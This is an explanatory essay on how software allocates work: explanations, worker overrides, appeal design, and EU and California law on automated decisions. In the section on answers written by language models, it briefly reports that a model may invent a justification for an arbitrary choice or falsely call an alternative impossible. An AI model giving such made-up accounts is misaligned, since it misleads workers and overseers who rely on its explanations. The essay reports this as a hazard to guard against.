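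The participants were also repairing schedules for other people and knew that each one needed work, whereas a picker who receives her list has no warning that it might need changes. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) studied people in a role similar to the participants', supervising a ship's collision-avoidance system. They liked the system's contrastive explanations, but the explanations added to their workload, and some were unsure whether they had enough information to accept or reject a manoeuvre.

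A more direct test would give workers a mix of sound and flawed allocations, each with an explanation, and count how often workers dropped their objections. Suppose 60 percent objected to each kind at first. If explanations reduced this to 20 percent for sound allocations and 50 percent for flawed ones, they would be helping workers tell the two apart. If both fell to 20 percent, the explanations would be reducing objections without helping workers judge the allocations.

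### Answers written by language models

Language models make it easy to ask a coordinator a question in ordinary words and get a fluent reply, but the reply may be wrong even when the allocation and the cost table are right. Lera-Leri and colleagues warn that a reply may wrongly describe a person's alternative as impossible, or refer to "constraints" without identifying any.

Their method leaves the reasoning to a solver. It adds the person's request to the original problem, along with a requirement that the new solution be at least as good as the old one, and checks whether any solution meets all of these conditions. There are three possible results:

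- **A solution exists.** The person's alternative is as good as the coordinator's choice.
- **The request conflicts with the rules.** For example, a nurse has asked for a shift that she is not qualified to work.
- **The request is possible but makes the result worse.** The conflict then involves the requirement to match the original solution.

If no solution exists, the solver finds a small set of conditions that cannot all be met, but where dropping any one makes the rest compatible. The method links conditions that concern the same decisions and labels each in plain words. The language model only has to turn this network of reasons into prose.

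In the worked example, a student asks why a programming course is not in semester 4. The student must take it before a second course, which is required for a compulsory course in semester 5. The second course runs only in spring, and semester 4 is a spring semester, so a student who took programming then could not take the second course before semester 5. The compulsory course does not run in semester 6, so the student could not postpone it either. Lera-Leri and colleagues tested the method on degree plans and project schedules, and found that the network helped the model include more of the relevant reasons and make fewer errors.

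It is particularly important for trust that the coordinator can find when a person's alternative is just as good as its own choice. If two nurses are equally suited to a Saturday shift and the software chose the one whose name came first, there is no reason to prefer that choice. A language model required to justify it may invent a reason, whereas the coordinator could use the solver's result to report that either nurse could have had the day off.

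The system can still mistranslate a question into a constraint. *OptiChat* (2025) tested a system in which a language model either calls a ready-made function or writes code to query an optimisation model. The 172 test questions included "why not" questions of the kind a worker would ask. Accuracy was high overall, though the smallest model did worse in every category, and newer models have since replaced those tested. Some of the errors occurred because the model chose the wrong function or wrote code that did not do what the user intended. If Ana asks why she can't swap task 3 for task 2 and the system tests what happens when Ben takes on task 3 as well, she will get a correct answer to a question she did not ask. She could catch the mistake if the system showed her the alternative it tested.

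## When people follow, override or work around an allocation

A worker who still dislikes her tasks after hearing the coordinator's explanation may do them anyway, override the allocation on her own authority, or quietly work around it. Ratings of fairness or satisfaction are a poor guide to which she will do. Studies of what people did when a machine directed their work are better evidence.

### Working under a robot's schedule

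Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015), in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, tested how much say people want in allocating work when they also have to do it. They had already presented the first of their two experiments at a robotics conference in 2014. In that experiment, 24 people recruited around a university campus each worked with a robot and a human assistant, played by a researcher, to assemble a Lego model from eight kits of parts. Each kit involved two jobs, fetching and inspecting it and then building it, which made 16 in total. The robot could fetch kits but not build them.

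Each participant did this three times: once allocating all the jobs themselves, once choosing their own jobs and leaving the robot to divide the rest, and once with the robot allocating everything. The robot aimed to keep the team's largest workload as small as possible, as in the rule that minimises the heavier load for Ana and Ben. It also decided the order of the jobs in all three versions.

| Who allocated the jobs | Average time to plan | Average time to assemble |
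|---|---|---|
| Participant | 315 seconds | 582 seconds |
| Participant and robot | 108 seconds | 564 seconds |
| Robot | 30 seconds | 520 seconds |

Participants were most willing to work with the robot again when it allocated everything, and least willing when they had to allocate everything themselves. The researchers had expected people to like shared control best. One participant called the planning "a headache". Another disagreed: "There is something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers."

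The result is weaker evidence against giving workers a say than it first appears. Participants with full control had to compare three workers' times for each job and write out a complete plan on paper. A worker with a right to override only needs to act when something is wrong with the plan. Some participants suggested letting the robot assign jobs and people override it if they became bored or overwhelmed, but the experiment did not include this option. Nobody could refuse a job, so the experiment could not measure an acceptance rate. The robot's schedules were also close to the best possible, so deferring to it was sensible. Gombolay and colleagues point out that participants worked for a single 90-minute session and that no robot threatened their livelihoods.

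In the second experiment, a human co-leader took the robot's place and pretended to plan with pen and paper, while the same software produced the schedules. Participants felt that the human understood and appreciated them more than the robot did. But authority over the allocation improved their opinion of the robot more than their opinion of the human.

The type of co-leader also affected how much work people took on. When participants chose their own jobs alongside the robot, they gave themselves about 12 percent more working time than the robot would have, but alongside the human they gave themselves about 11 percent less. Gombolay and colleagues suggest that people underestimate how long their own work will take, and do so more when their teammate is a robot. Employers who let staff choose their own tasks may therefore have to watch for overload as well as shirking.

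#### Later experiments with robots

A more recent experiment had the opposite result. In *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (2026), people worked with a robot to assemble a tangram, a puzzle made of flat shapes. In one version they could influence who did what by speaking to the robot, and in the other the robot decided. All but one participant preferred to have a say.

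The difference may come from how long it takes people to have a say. Speaking a command takes a moment, while planning for three workers on paper took about five minutes. In the tangram experiment, the robot also set the pace when it was in charge, and one participant preferred the voice commands because the work went faster. People in both studies may have favoured the arrangement that let them get on with the job. This fits Gombolay and colleagues' suggestion that workers could care more about being in a team that works smoothly than about having authority.

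Participants in the tangram experiment also understood little about the robot's decisions. Only 31 percent correctly identified that the decisions depended on the requirements of the task and the distance between hand and object. Another 38 percent could not understand the reasons, and 30 percent had paid no attention to them. The one person who preferred the robot's decisions did not understand them either, but believed the robot was optimising the collaboration.

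*A Unified Architecture for Dynamic Role Allocation and Collaborative Task Planning* (2023) describes a system in which a worker can freely override an allocation by rejecting a job, which then goes to the robot. This is easy to permit when a robot picks up the rejected work. But if Ana could pass task 1 to Ben in the same way, her load would fall from 6 to 4 and his would rise from 5 to 9.

### Good and bad advice on a labour ward

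In *Robotic Assistance in Coordination of Patient Care*, Gombolay, Yang and colleagues (2016) studied whether people adjust when the quality of a machine's advice changes during an experiment. They compared advice from a robot with advice from a computer.

People can err by rejecting a good recommendation or accepting a bad one. They made each error at similar rates with the robot and the computer. After the quality of the recommendations changed, people who worked with the robot seemed to adjust their reliance more appropriately than those who worked with the computer.

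The finding should somewhat reassure a hospital that worries about staff deferring to a robot because it has a body. But error rates would also be similar if people accepted bad advice from both machines equally often. To judge whether staff trusted either machine too much, a hospital would need to know how often they accepted bad recommendations and how much harm those recommendations would have done.

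The researchers then ran a pilot on a working labour ward, where a robot advised resource nurses, who coordinate staff and beds. Other staff would still have received their allocations from a resource nurse, so the pilot does not show how staff respond when a machine assigns them directly.

### Departures from packing instructions

Workers in an ordinary warehouse have many chances to depart from a machine's instructions, and the warehouse records when they do. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studies packers at Alibaba, where Zhang also helped run the pick-list experiment. An algorithm told the packers which items to put in which box and in what order, so the study concerns instructions for doing a task, not the choice of who does it.

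Packers departed from the instructions for 5.8 percent of packages, and this slowed packing. Sun and colleagues divide these departures into two types. In an information deviation, the worker has a better solution based on information the algorithm lacks. In a complexity deviation, the worker is unable or unwilling to follow the instructions exactly, for example because a tight arrangement of many odd-shaped items is hard to reproduce.

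The researchers then changed the algorithm instead of the workers' behaviour. The new algorithm used machine learning to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box, and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. According to Olin Blog, the time saved was worth more than the cost of the extra material, and Alibaba could save over $2.6 million a year.

Sun and colleagues tested the new version by randomly assigning orders to the old or the new algorithm. Among the packages that the new one targeted, workers switched to a larger box 23.8 percent of the time, down from 29.5 percent, and average packing time fell by 4.5 percent. The time saving is the more useful result, because workers may switch less often without thinking any better of the software. If it already specifies the box a worker would have chosen, she no longer counts as departing from the instructions.

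A coordinator could learn from overrides in a similar way. If nurses who live far away regularly swap their early shifts, the roster could stop giving them so many. But someone else has to work the shifts a nurse avoids, whereas a packer who chooses a larger box takes nothing from other packers. If a coordinator learned to give fewer heavy lists to pickers who refuse them, it would give those lists to pickers who do not complain. Refusing would then have the same effect as exaggerating how hard the work is for them.

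The coordinator would need to know why people overrode it, because the log shows only that an item was not picked. A picker who skips a shelf because the aisle is flooded has information that should change everyone's lists. If she skips it because the instructions were confusing, the employer should rewrite them.

### The effect of slight control

People may be more willing to rely on an algorithm if they can change its output, even slightly. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016; journal version 2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to predict high school students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test. Participants could use their own predictions or those of a statistical model, which they learned was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. More accurate predictions earned a larger bonus.

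The first study had 288 participants. When they had to use the model's predictions unchanged, 32 percent chose to use the model. The share was 76 percent when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and 73 percent when they could replace 10 of the 20 predictions. People who could make changes also predicted more accurately, because more of them used the model.

The second study, with 816 people recruited online, varied the size of the permitted adjustment.

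| Largest adjustment allowed | Chose the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.33 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.61 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.00 |

The limit made no significant difference as long as people could change something. An adjustment of 2 percentiles was also worth very little to them. Even if every adjustment had been in the right direction, the model's average error would have fallen only from 17.5 to 15.5. The bonus fell by 10 cents for every 5 percentiles of error, and both figures are in the 15 to 20 band, so a participant whose model performed as advertised would have earned the same bonus with or without the adjustments.

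Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control but not necessarily more of it. In a third study, people who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied with the process, more likely to believe that the model was better than they were, and more likely to use an algorithm again. That belief was sound, because people who relied on the model did much better. But the adjustments did not make the underlying model more accurate. If the same happened with a poor coordinator, a token choice could lead workers to trust the coordinator more than they should.

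An employer might apply the idea by letting a picker choose the order of her rounds or exchange one list a week. The forecasting studies do not show whether this would work, because their participants could reject the model altogether and their adjustments affected only their own bonuses. A picker usually has to do one whole list or another, and the list she gives up goes to a colleague.

### Declining, logging off and working around

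Workers have informal as well as formal control. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) cites earlier research on how people resist, adapt to and work around algorithmic management, including in platform work. In one study, warehouse workers appeared to comply while playing "work games" that subverted the metrics.

Couriers can override any allocation on platforms that let them decline offers. They may decline because a job is too far away, or to bargain for higher pay. Suppose an app offers a delivery at £4 and adds 50p each time a courier declines. If the couriers nearby agree to refuse anything under £6, the offer reaches £6 after four refusals. The agreement fails if one of them accepts less, and the couriers lose work if the app sends fewer offers to people who often decline.

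Drivers who log off together exploit a different rule. If pay rises when few drivers are available, they can create an apparent shortage, wait for pay to rise and log on again. If the software gives priority to whoever is closest to a restaurant, a courier can gain an advantage by waiting outside. These tactics only work if the software follows its rules reliably. The couriers may depend on that while doubting that whoever set the rules had their interests in mind, so their behaviour is hard to classify as either trust or distrust.

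Other workers depart from instructions because they cannot do the job otherwise. *In Weak Job Market, Middle Managers Increasingly Forced to Feign AI Success* (Enriquez, 2026) includes an account by a sociologist who studied gig workers of a message that an Amazon driver posted to an employee chat in 2019. The software had given him a delivery route with no way in and no way out. He could ignore the route, deliver the package and automatically get a citation on his file, or he could follow it and drive in circles for hours without making the delivery. Other drivers replied with nearly a hundred similar problems over the next week.

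A thread like this attracts people with complaints, so it can't be used to estimate how often the routes were wrong. But it illustrates how penalties can make records misleading. A driver given an impossible route has a citation recorded if he breaks the rule and a failed delivery if he obeys it. Neither record shows that the route was impossible, so the next driver may be given it too. Enriquez argues that workplace systems need override features that employees can use without being penalised.

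### When overriding makes things worse

Free overrides also have a drawback, because workers are sometimes wrong. Suppose 20 of a coordinator's 100 allocations are wrong. A worker flags 15 of these, but also 16 of the 80 that are right. She is good at telling them apart, flagging 75 percent of the wrong allocations and only 20 percent of the right ones.

If she overrides all 31, she fixes 15 allocations and spoils 16, assuming that every change to a right one makes it worse. The number of wrong allocations rises from 20 to 21. Although her judgement is sound, she makes more mistakes than she corrects because right allocations are four times as common as wrong ones, so even a low rate of false alarms spoils many of them.

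The result depends on how good the coordinator is. In general, if *p* is the share of allocations that are wrong, overriding every flagged one reduces the number of errors only when

0.75*p* > 0.20(1 − *p*)

which is true if *p* is above about 21 percent. In the week after a stock move, when perhaps 40 of 100 allocations are wrong, the same worker would fix 30 and spoil 12, leaving 22 wrong. If the coordinator improved until only 5 were wrong, she would fix about 4 and spoil 19. A right to override that was valuable in the first month could therefore do harm a year later, unless she learned to flag less as the system improved.

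Counting errors also treats them all as equally serious. If a wrong allocation sends an injured picker to lift heavy boxes, while overriding a right one adds five minutes to someone's round, then fixing 15 wrong allocations and spoiling 16 right ones does much more good than harm. Some overrides of right allocations would do no harm, such as a swap between two equally suitable nurses.

An employer can try to keep the good overrides and prevent the bad ones by requiring a reason or a review. The table continues the example with invented but plausible figures. In the third row, the worker has to give a reason, which leads her to drop half of her bad overrides and one good one. In the fourth, a reviewer approves 12 of the 15 good overrides and 4 of the 16 bad ones. In the last, she has to give a reason but fears that it will count against her, so she overrides only in the most obvious cases.

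| Arrangement | Allocations fixed | Allocations spoiled | Wrong allocations left | Allocations carried out unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overrides | 0 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Free override | 15 | 16 | 21 | 69 |
| Override with a reason | 14 | 8 | 14 | 78 |
| Override after review | 12 | 4 | 12 | 84 |
| Override with a reason, under fear of penalties | 5 | 2 | 17 | 93 |

Review leaves the fewest errors here, but someone has to examine 31 cases, which takes more than five hours at ten minutes each. Review also helps only if the reviewer has information that the coordinator lacks. A manager who relies on the same faulty records would reject the good overrides along with the bad ones.

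### Free, reasoned or reviewed

People should be able to override an allocation without first giving a reason or getting approval when waiting is dangerous or pointless. A picker who sees that a shelf is about to collapse should not have to type an explanation first, and the Amazon driver did not need a second opinion on a route with no way in. The same can apply when a mistake would do little harm and mainly affect the person who made it, as when a picker walks the aisles in a different order.

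Asking for a reason makes sense when the override slightly affects other people or reveals something missing from the records. Workers can give the reason afterwards and keep it short, such as "lift out of order". The reason lets the employer separate information deviations from complexity deviations and correct the data before the next shift. But the example shows how easily the requirement can backfire if workers expect their reasons to be used against them.

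Review is useful, if there is time for it, when an override is hard to undo or moves a substantial burden to a colleague. It is also useful when the person overriding has something to gain. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, reports that managers could improve on a model's forecasts by overriding it selectively when past data were limited or conditions uncertain. They could also make forecasts worse when they were under pressure from stakeholders or had the wrong incentives. A worker who wants to pass on her heaviest task may know more about it than the software does, but she also stands to gain from the override.

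Some cases need both a right to refuse a task and a way to appeal. When Ana has hurt her back, tasks 1 and 3 give her a load of 10, and task 3 accounts for 8 of it. She should be free to refuse task 3 immediately, because lifting could injure her further, but this does not entitle her to decide who does it instead. Exchanging it for Ben's task 2 would lower her load to 5 and raise his from 5 to 7. This is better for the team, since the heavier load falls from 10 to 7, but Ben should have a chance to object before he gets the extra work. If he and Ana cannot agree, they need to be able to appeal to someone with the power to settle it.

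### Compliance as evidence of trust

An employer who compared the last two rows of the override table only by compliance would prefer the workplace where people are afraid. Workers there carry out 93 percent of allocations unchanged, compared with 84 percent under review, but 17 allocations are still wrong, compared with 12 under review.

Fear can also increase when the software has not changed. Enriquez interviewed 50 middle managers over eight months from spring 2025 and found that, with jobs hard to find, they accepted more shifts and voiced fewer complaints. Some pretended that an AI tool had written drafts they had written themselves, because their executives expected the tool to succeed. One researcher's interviews are not a representative survey, but they suggest that a rise in compliance or reported AI use could reflect the job market.

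Even without a formal penalty, expectations at work can turn a recommendation that workers may officially ignore into what is in effect an order. Lee and colleagues interviewed 16 US workers who used AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. In the management group, software directed people's work or made recommendations that became the expected course of action because of formal oversight, workplace norms or colleagues' expectations. Only five interviewees were in this group, so the study cannot show how common this is. Lee and colleagues also found that people could remain accountable for results after the authority to decide had moved to the software. A shift leader in that position may follow the roster partly so that they can point to it if the shift goes badly.

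Other workers comply because they defer too much. The person who preferred the tangram robot's decisions without understanding them would probably have followed bad ones too. When the scheduling tool at Terranova recommended a schedule that was not the best available, no respondent found a better one. These people trust the machine, but their compliance doesn't show that their trust is calibrated.

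Good output does not show that people are satisfied with an allocation either. Dong and colleagues report that the Minecraft players whose AI manager paid them less were no less motivated. When the robot in Jung and colleagues' tower-building task gave teammates unequal numbers of blocks, the towers were not significantly shorter, but teams were 0.73 standard deviations less satisfied with their relationships.

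Overrides are equally poor evidence of distrust. A packer who uses a larger box because the items will not fit may still think highly of the software in general, and a courier who declines a £4 delivery may object only to the pay.

A better measure is whether workers override wrong allocations more often than right ones. An employer could ask an independent person to check a random sample of allocations, including those that workers carried out without comment, and then compare the override rates for right and wrong ones. A worker who overrides 5 percent of the right allocations and 60 percent of the wrong ones relies on the coordinator selectively. A worker who overrides 5 percent of each either can't tell the difference or won't act on it, and the employer can find out which only if there is no penalty for overriding.

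## How appeals work, and what the law requires

An appeal can change the allocation, whereas a challenge only produces an explanation. Suppose Ana has hurt her back, but the coordinator still counts task 3 as a load of 4 for her instead of 8. A contrastive explanation may help her find the mistake, but she still has task 3 unless someone has a duty to act on what she says.

*Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists five kinds of barrier that stop people from contesting an algorithmic decision. One is opacity, when a person does not know why the decision went against them. The others are an explanation with no evidence behind it, no route of appeal, a formal procedure that sets unrealistic standards, and one that offers no remedy. The paper argues that research and regulation have focused on opacity, so an employer who only improves the coordinator's explanations may leave most of the barriers in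 place.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes contesting a decision from seeking recourse, in which the person thinks the decision is correct but wants to know how to get a different one. A clerk who never receives complex files because he lacks a qualification might seek recourse by earning it. If he already has the qualification but the records omit it, he has grounds to contest the decision.

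*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that the error may also lie outside the software's reasoning. In Ana's case, the error is in an outdated record.

### The steps of an appeal

Ana first needs to be told that software made the allocation, that she can appeal, and whom to ask. Ben also needs to be told about her appeal, because he may get the task she gives up.

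She then needs reasons specific enough to dispute, including the load the coordinator has recorded for each of her tasks. If it only stated its objective in general terms, she would have nothing to correct.

The employer also has to decide which grounds for appeal to allow. A worker might argue that a figure is wrong, that the coordinator broke its own rule, that the rule ignores something important, or that the rule is unfair. If the employer hears only appeals about calculation errors, Ana will lose, because the calculation has no errors. Objections to the rule are harder to handle case by case. A shift leader can correct Ana's figure, but the choice between evening out loads and minimising total work affects everyone, so it is better discussed with staff representatives.

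The reviewer must have the authority to change the allocation and must have access to information that the coordinator lacked, such as a doctor's note or Ana's account of her injury. It also helps if the reviewer has no stake in the result. A manager whose bonus depends on getting parcels onto the noon lorry, for example, has a reason to leave the strongest lifter on the heaviest list.

A useful deadline for deciding an appeal depends on how long the allocation lasts. A nurse who sees her roster three weeks ahead can get an answer before the first shift. A picker's round may be over within the hour, so even a same-day decision would come too late to change it. The picker needs someone on the floor who can change a list at once, and a slower appeal can cover the following days' lists.

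Until the reviewer decides, someone has to do the work. Unionised workplaces in North America commonly follow the principle "work now, grieve later", with an exception for dangerous work. This rule stops people from putting off unpleasant tasks by appealing, but it also lets an employer who answers slowly get the work done even if the allocation was wrong. It could be reasonable to make a nurse work a disputed Saturday if nobody can settle the matter in time, but Ana should not have to lift boxes with an injured back while she waits.

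If Ana's appeal succeeds before the shift, the reviewer enters the correct figure and runs the allocation again, and task 3 goes to Ben. If she has already done the work, the employer can only make up for it afterward. It could give her a lighter list the next day, but that would give Ben more work. Paying her, or giving her time off and bringing in extra staff to cover it, would put the cost on the employer instead.

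Finally, the employer has to correct whatever caused the error. If the reviewer moves task 3 to Ben but leaves the 4 in the table, Ana will get the same allocation on her next shift and have to appeal again. The software itself may also be at fault. If it has no place to enter an injury, it will make the same mistake with every injured picker, including those who never appeal.

### Why few appeals do not prove acceptance

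Suppose a coordinator makes 1,000 allocations, of which 100 are wrong. Workers notice half of the wrong ones, appeal against a fifth of those they notice, and win 60 percent of their appeals. The number of errors corrected is

1,000 × 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.60 = 6

The employer receives ten appeals, or one for every hundred allocations. Another 94 wrong allocations stand, and workers noticed 44 of these, so an employer that looked only at the number of appeals might mistakenly conclude that staff accept nearly all allocations. The next table shows what would happen if the employer perfected one stage and left the others unchanged.

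| Change | Appeals | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 |
| Reviewers uphold every appeal | 10 | 10 |
| Workers notice every error | 20 | 12 |
| Workers appeal against every error they notice | 50 | 30 |

In this example, making workers more willing to appeal makes the biggest difference, because only a fifth of the errors they notice reach a reviewer, while improving the reviewers helps least. Workers may not appeal because the round is already over, the form takes longer than the task, or they expect the manager to hold the appeal against them. A worker who overestimates how hard her colleagues find their tasks may not notice an error.

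A much better coordinator could produce the same ten appeals. If only 20 of the 1,000 allocations were wrong, and workers noticed half of these and appealed every time, the employer would again receive ten. In practice, some appeals would also be against correct allocations, which makes the count even harder to interpret. Checking 100 allocations at random would be more informative. In the original example, this would find about ten errors, more than appeals corrected in all 1,000.

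Each appeal would be more valuable if the employer corrected the cause of the error as well as the individual case. If each of the six successful appeals led the employer to fix a record that had caused five other errors, the six appeals would correct 36 errors in total.

### Experiments on contesting a decision

Research on contesting algorithms has mostly concerned decisions other than who does which task. The closest experiment to work allocation is about sharing food.

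#### Changing an algorithm's division

In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019), Lee, Jain and colleagues gave 71 people in 23 groups snacks and drinks to divide and keep. The groups used Spliddit, a public website that runs fair-division algorithms. Participants entered their preferences separately, saw the result and rated its fairness. They rated it again after seeing how the algorithm worked and everyone's preferences. Each person could then try other divisions, and the group discussed whether to change the result before participants rated it a third time.

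The explanation had mixed effects. One participant stopped feeling sorry for someone who had received two items she disliked when she saw how much he wanted them. Others saw that a member of their group had received far less than everyone else by the algorithm's own measure, and thought the result was less fair.

Letting groups change the division had a more consistent effect. Only 22 percent of the groups changed anything, but Lee and colleagues report that all the groups considered the algorithm's allocation fair afterwards. Seventeen participants tried alternatives and concluded that the original might be the best available.

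Discussion also revealed information that the preference scores left out. One participant wanted an item for her flight, and another, on learning this, thought she should have it. But the scores could discourage people from speaking. Eleven participants found it hard to argue against the scores. In one group, one member offered an item to another who valued it more, and both were happy with the exchange. A third objected that it would lower the giver's score, and the group left the division unchanged.

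The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from control. Every group went through the stages in the same order, so discussion and extra time could also have raised the ratings. The groups also had no boss, whereas Ana would have to persuade a reviewer who has the employer's interests in mind, and could not settle the matter with Ben over a shared screen. Twelve participants blamed unsatisfactory results on the preferences people had entered and not on the algorithm, an attitude an employer might welcome even when the algorithm was at fault.

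#### Explanation, oversight and the right to contest

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 267 people online to judge a bank that had rejected a loan application from a fictional customer, Kim. The descriptions they read varied in whether the loan was for a home or a holiday, whether the bank explained the rejection, whether an employee checked cases in which the bank's algorithm had low confidence, and whether Kim could contest the result.

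Explanations made people rate the information Kim received as fairer. A right to contest made them rate the procedure as fairer, and these ratings predicted overall fairness more strongly than ratings of the information did. Human oversight had no detectable effect on how fair people thought the procedure was. An unplanned analysis suggested that it slightly lowered their ratings of the bank's consistency and lack of bias. An employer who has a manager check doubtful rosters may therefore still need to give nurses a way to appeal.

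In one version of the right to contest, Kim could object and add information, and the original decision-maker, human or machine, would reconsider the decision. In the other, a different human would decide again using the original information. The table shows how far people agreed, on a scale from −3 to 3, that Kim had a voice in the process and influence over the outcome.

| Kim's right to contest | Voice | Influence |
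|---|---|---|
| None | −1.84 | −1.69 |
| Add information, same decision-maker | −0.81 | −1.21 |
| New human decision, same information | −0.65 | −1.30 |

Both versions made the procedure seem fairer by similar amounts, yet most people still thought that Kim had little voice or influence. The difference between the versions would matter to Ana. If she could add information, the same software would correct her figure and move task 3. A new human who saw only the original table would find the allocation reasonable and probably leave it unchanged.

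Participants read about somebody else's loan and never saw an appeal succeed or fail, so the study measures how people judge a right to contest from a description of it. Yurrita and colleagues also cite research on content moderation by Vaccaro and others, in which none of the appeal designs made people think the decision was fairer. Explanations can also have a limited effect. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, studied decisions such as loans and insurance, and found that the style of explanation affected people's sense of justice mainly when they could compare several styles.

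#### What people want from a reviewer

*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed policy submissions about contesting algorithmic decisions. The submissions proposed familiar processes, such as complaints procedures, ombudsmen and human review, but few considered whether these suit algorithmic decisions. Organisations designed such processes to catch human errors and biases. A reviewer who can spot a manager's favouritism may not think to check whether an algorithm's cost table is out of date.

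The same researchers later asked why people generally prefer a human reviewer to an algorithmic one. *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) found that this preference was stronger among people with a greater desire for control over their lives. This fits the researchers' theory that people see human reviewers as easier to influence. Workers' demand for human review is therefore not good evidence that humans review allocations more accurately. A reviewer who can be persuaded can learn about Ana's back, but may also give in to whichever colleague argues best.

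It may matter which person reviews an appeal. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) studied how the make-up of the decision-maker affects perceived fairness in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, and considered the decision-maker's perceived ability, benevolence and integrity. Workers may trust a coordinator on the same grounds, so a reviewer they think is incompetent or biased is unlikely to reassure them.

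### Reviewers who defer to the machine

Human review adds little if the reviewer approves whatever the software proposed. In the earlier example, reviewers upheld six of the ten appeals. If they had deferred to the coordinator in nine of the ten, they would have corrected only one of the 100 wrong allocations, but the employer could still have said that a person considered every appeal.

*Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2022) found signs of such deference in an online experiment. When participants had to delegate a decision fully, 66 percent preferred an algorithm's recommendations to equally accurate human ones. This share rose by 7 percentage points when they could monitor and adjust the recommendations. But they adjusted the algorithm's recommendations less than another person's, and they were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate, so their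 oversight was not a reliable check on the algorithm.

Those participants were not hearing appeals. A worker's objection directs a reviewer's attention to a particular problem, so reviewers might defer to the software less than people who monitor a stream of recommendations. But they might defer more if they have two minutes per case and have to write a justification only when they disagree with the software.

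An employer can reduce the pressure to defer by asking the reviewer to read the worker's evidence and form a view before seeing the coordinator's reasons. It can also test reviewers by adding allocations with known errors to their queue. A reviewer who corrects only two out of 20 is mostly approving the allocations rather than examining them. The test should also include appeals against correct allocations, because otherwise a reviewer who upheld every appeal would get a perfect score.

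### The law in the EU and California

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data, and the Platform Work Directive (Directive 2024/2831) covers people who find work through digital platforms. California's "No Robo Bosses Act" restricts the use of software to discipline or dismiss employees.

| Law | Ordinary task allocation | Dismissal, suspension and pay |
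|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only if fully automated and significant for the worker | The same conditions apply, but they are easier to meet |
| Platform Work Directive | Yes, on digital labour platforms | Yes, with stronger protection, including a human decision on suspension and dismissal |
| California SB 947 | No, unless the allocation breaks another law | Discipline and dismissal, but not ordinary pay decisions |

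#### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

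These rights resemble an appeal, but their conditions exclude much everyday allocation. A pick list that adds ten minutes to a round is unlikely to count as significant, and a roster that a manager has genuinely reconsidered is not solely automated. A long series of small allocations that together determine someone's income is harder to classify.

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in cases that drivers had brought against Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. One case concerned accounts that Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had been involved, but the court found that Uber had not shown their role to be more than symbolic, and treated the closures as fully automated decisions.

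In the related cases about access to data, the court held that automated ride allocation and pricing can affect drivers significantly, and required the companies to provide meaningful information about the logic involved. For Ola, this included information about its use of fraud scores and earnings profiles. These rulings are important because they apply the GDPR to the allocation of work, but they mainly gave drivers information and did not entitle them to have a human reconsider every trip.

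Two later judgments by the EU's Court of Justice, both about credit checks, made the GDPR harder to avoid. In December 2023, the court ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation relies heavily on that score to decide. By the same reasoning, an employer might not escape Article 22 by having a manager approve whatever the software recommends. In February 2025, the court ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on their data. Yurrita and colleagues had noted in 2023 that Article 22 guarantees a right to contest a decision without expressly guaranteeing the explanation people need to do so, and the 2025 ruling partly fixes this.

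#### The Platform Work Directive

The directive applies much more directly to ordinary allocation. It covers automated systems that make or support decisions about access to work assignments, how those assignments are organised, earnings, safety, working time and the closure of accounts. It therefore still applies when a person makes the decision with a system's support.

Article 11 includes several of the steps Ana's appeal needed. A platform worker can get an explanation of a decision and discuss it with a contact person. They can also ask the platform to review the decision, and must receive a written reply with reasons within two weeks. If the decision infringed their rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, pay compensation. The platform must also take steps to prevent such decisions in future, if necessary by changing the system or no longer using it.

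Two weeks is a reasonable time to review a closed account but far too long for a delivery offer that expires in seconds. For ordinary allocation, the review can lead to compensation or a better rule but rarely to a different delivery. The duty to correct a decision also applies only when the decision infringes someone's rights, so a courier who gets an inconvenient but lawful route may receive only an answer.

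Workers have stronger protection against more serious decisions. If a platform restricts, suspends or closes an account, or refuses payment, it must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account. Article 10 also requires platforms to have staff with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and to protect them from punishment for doing so. That protection helps with reviewers who defer to the software because they fear the consequences of disagreeing, but not with those who trust it. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) adds that companies must consult workers' representatives before they introduce or substantially change such systems. This lets workers object to a rule itself.

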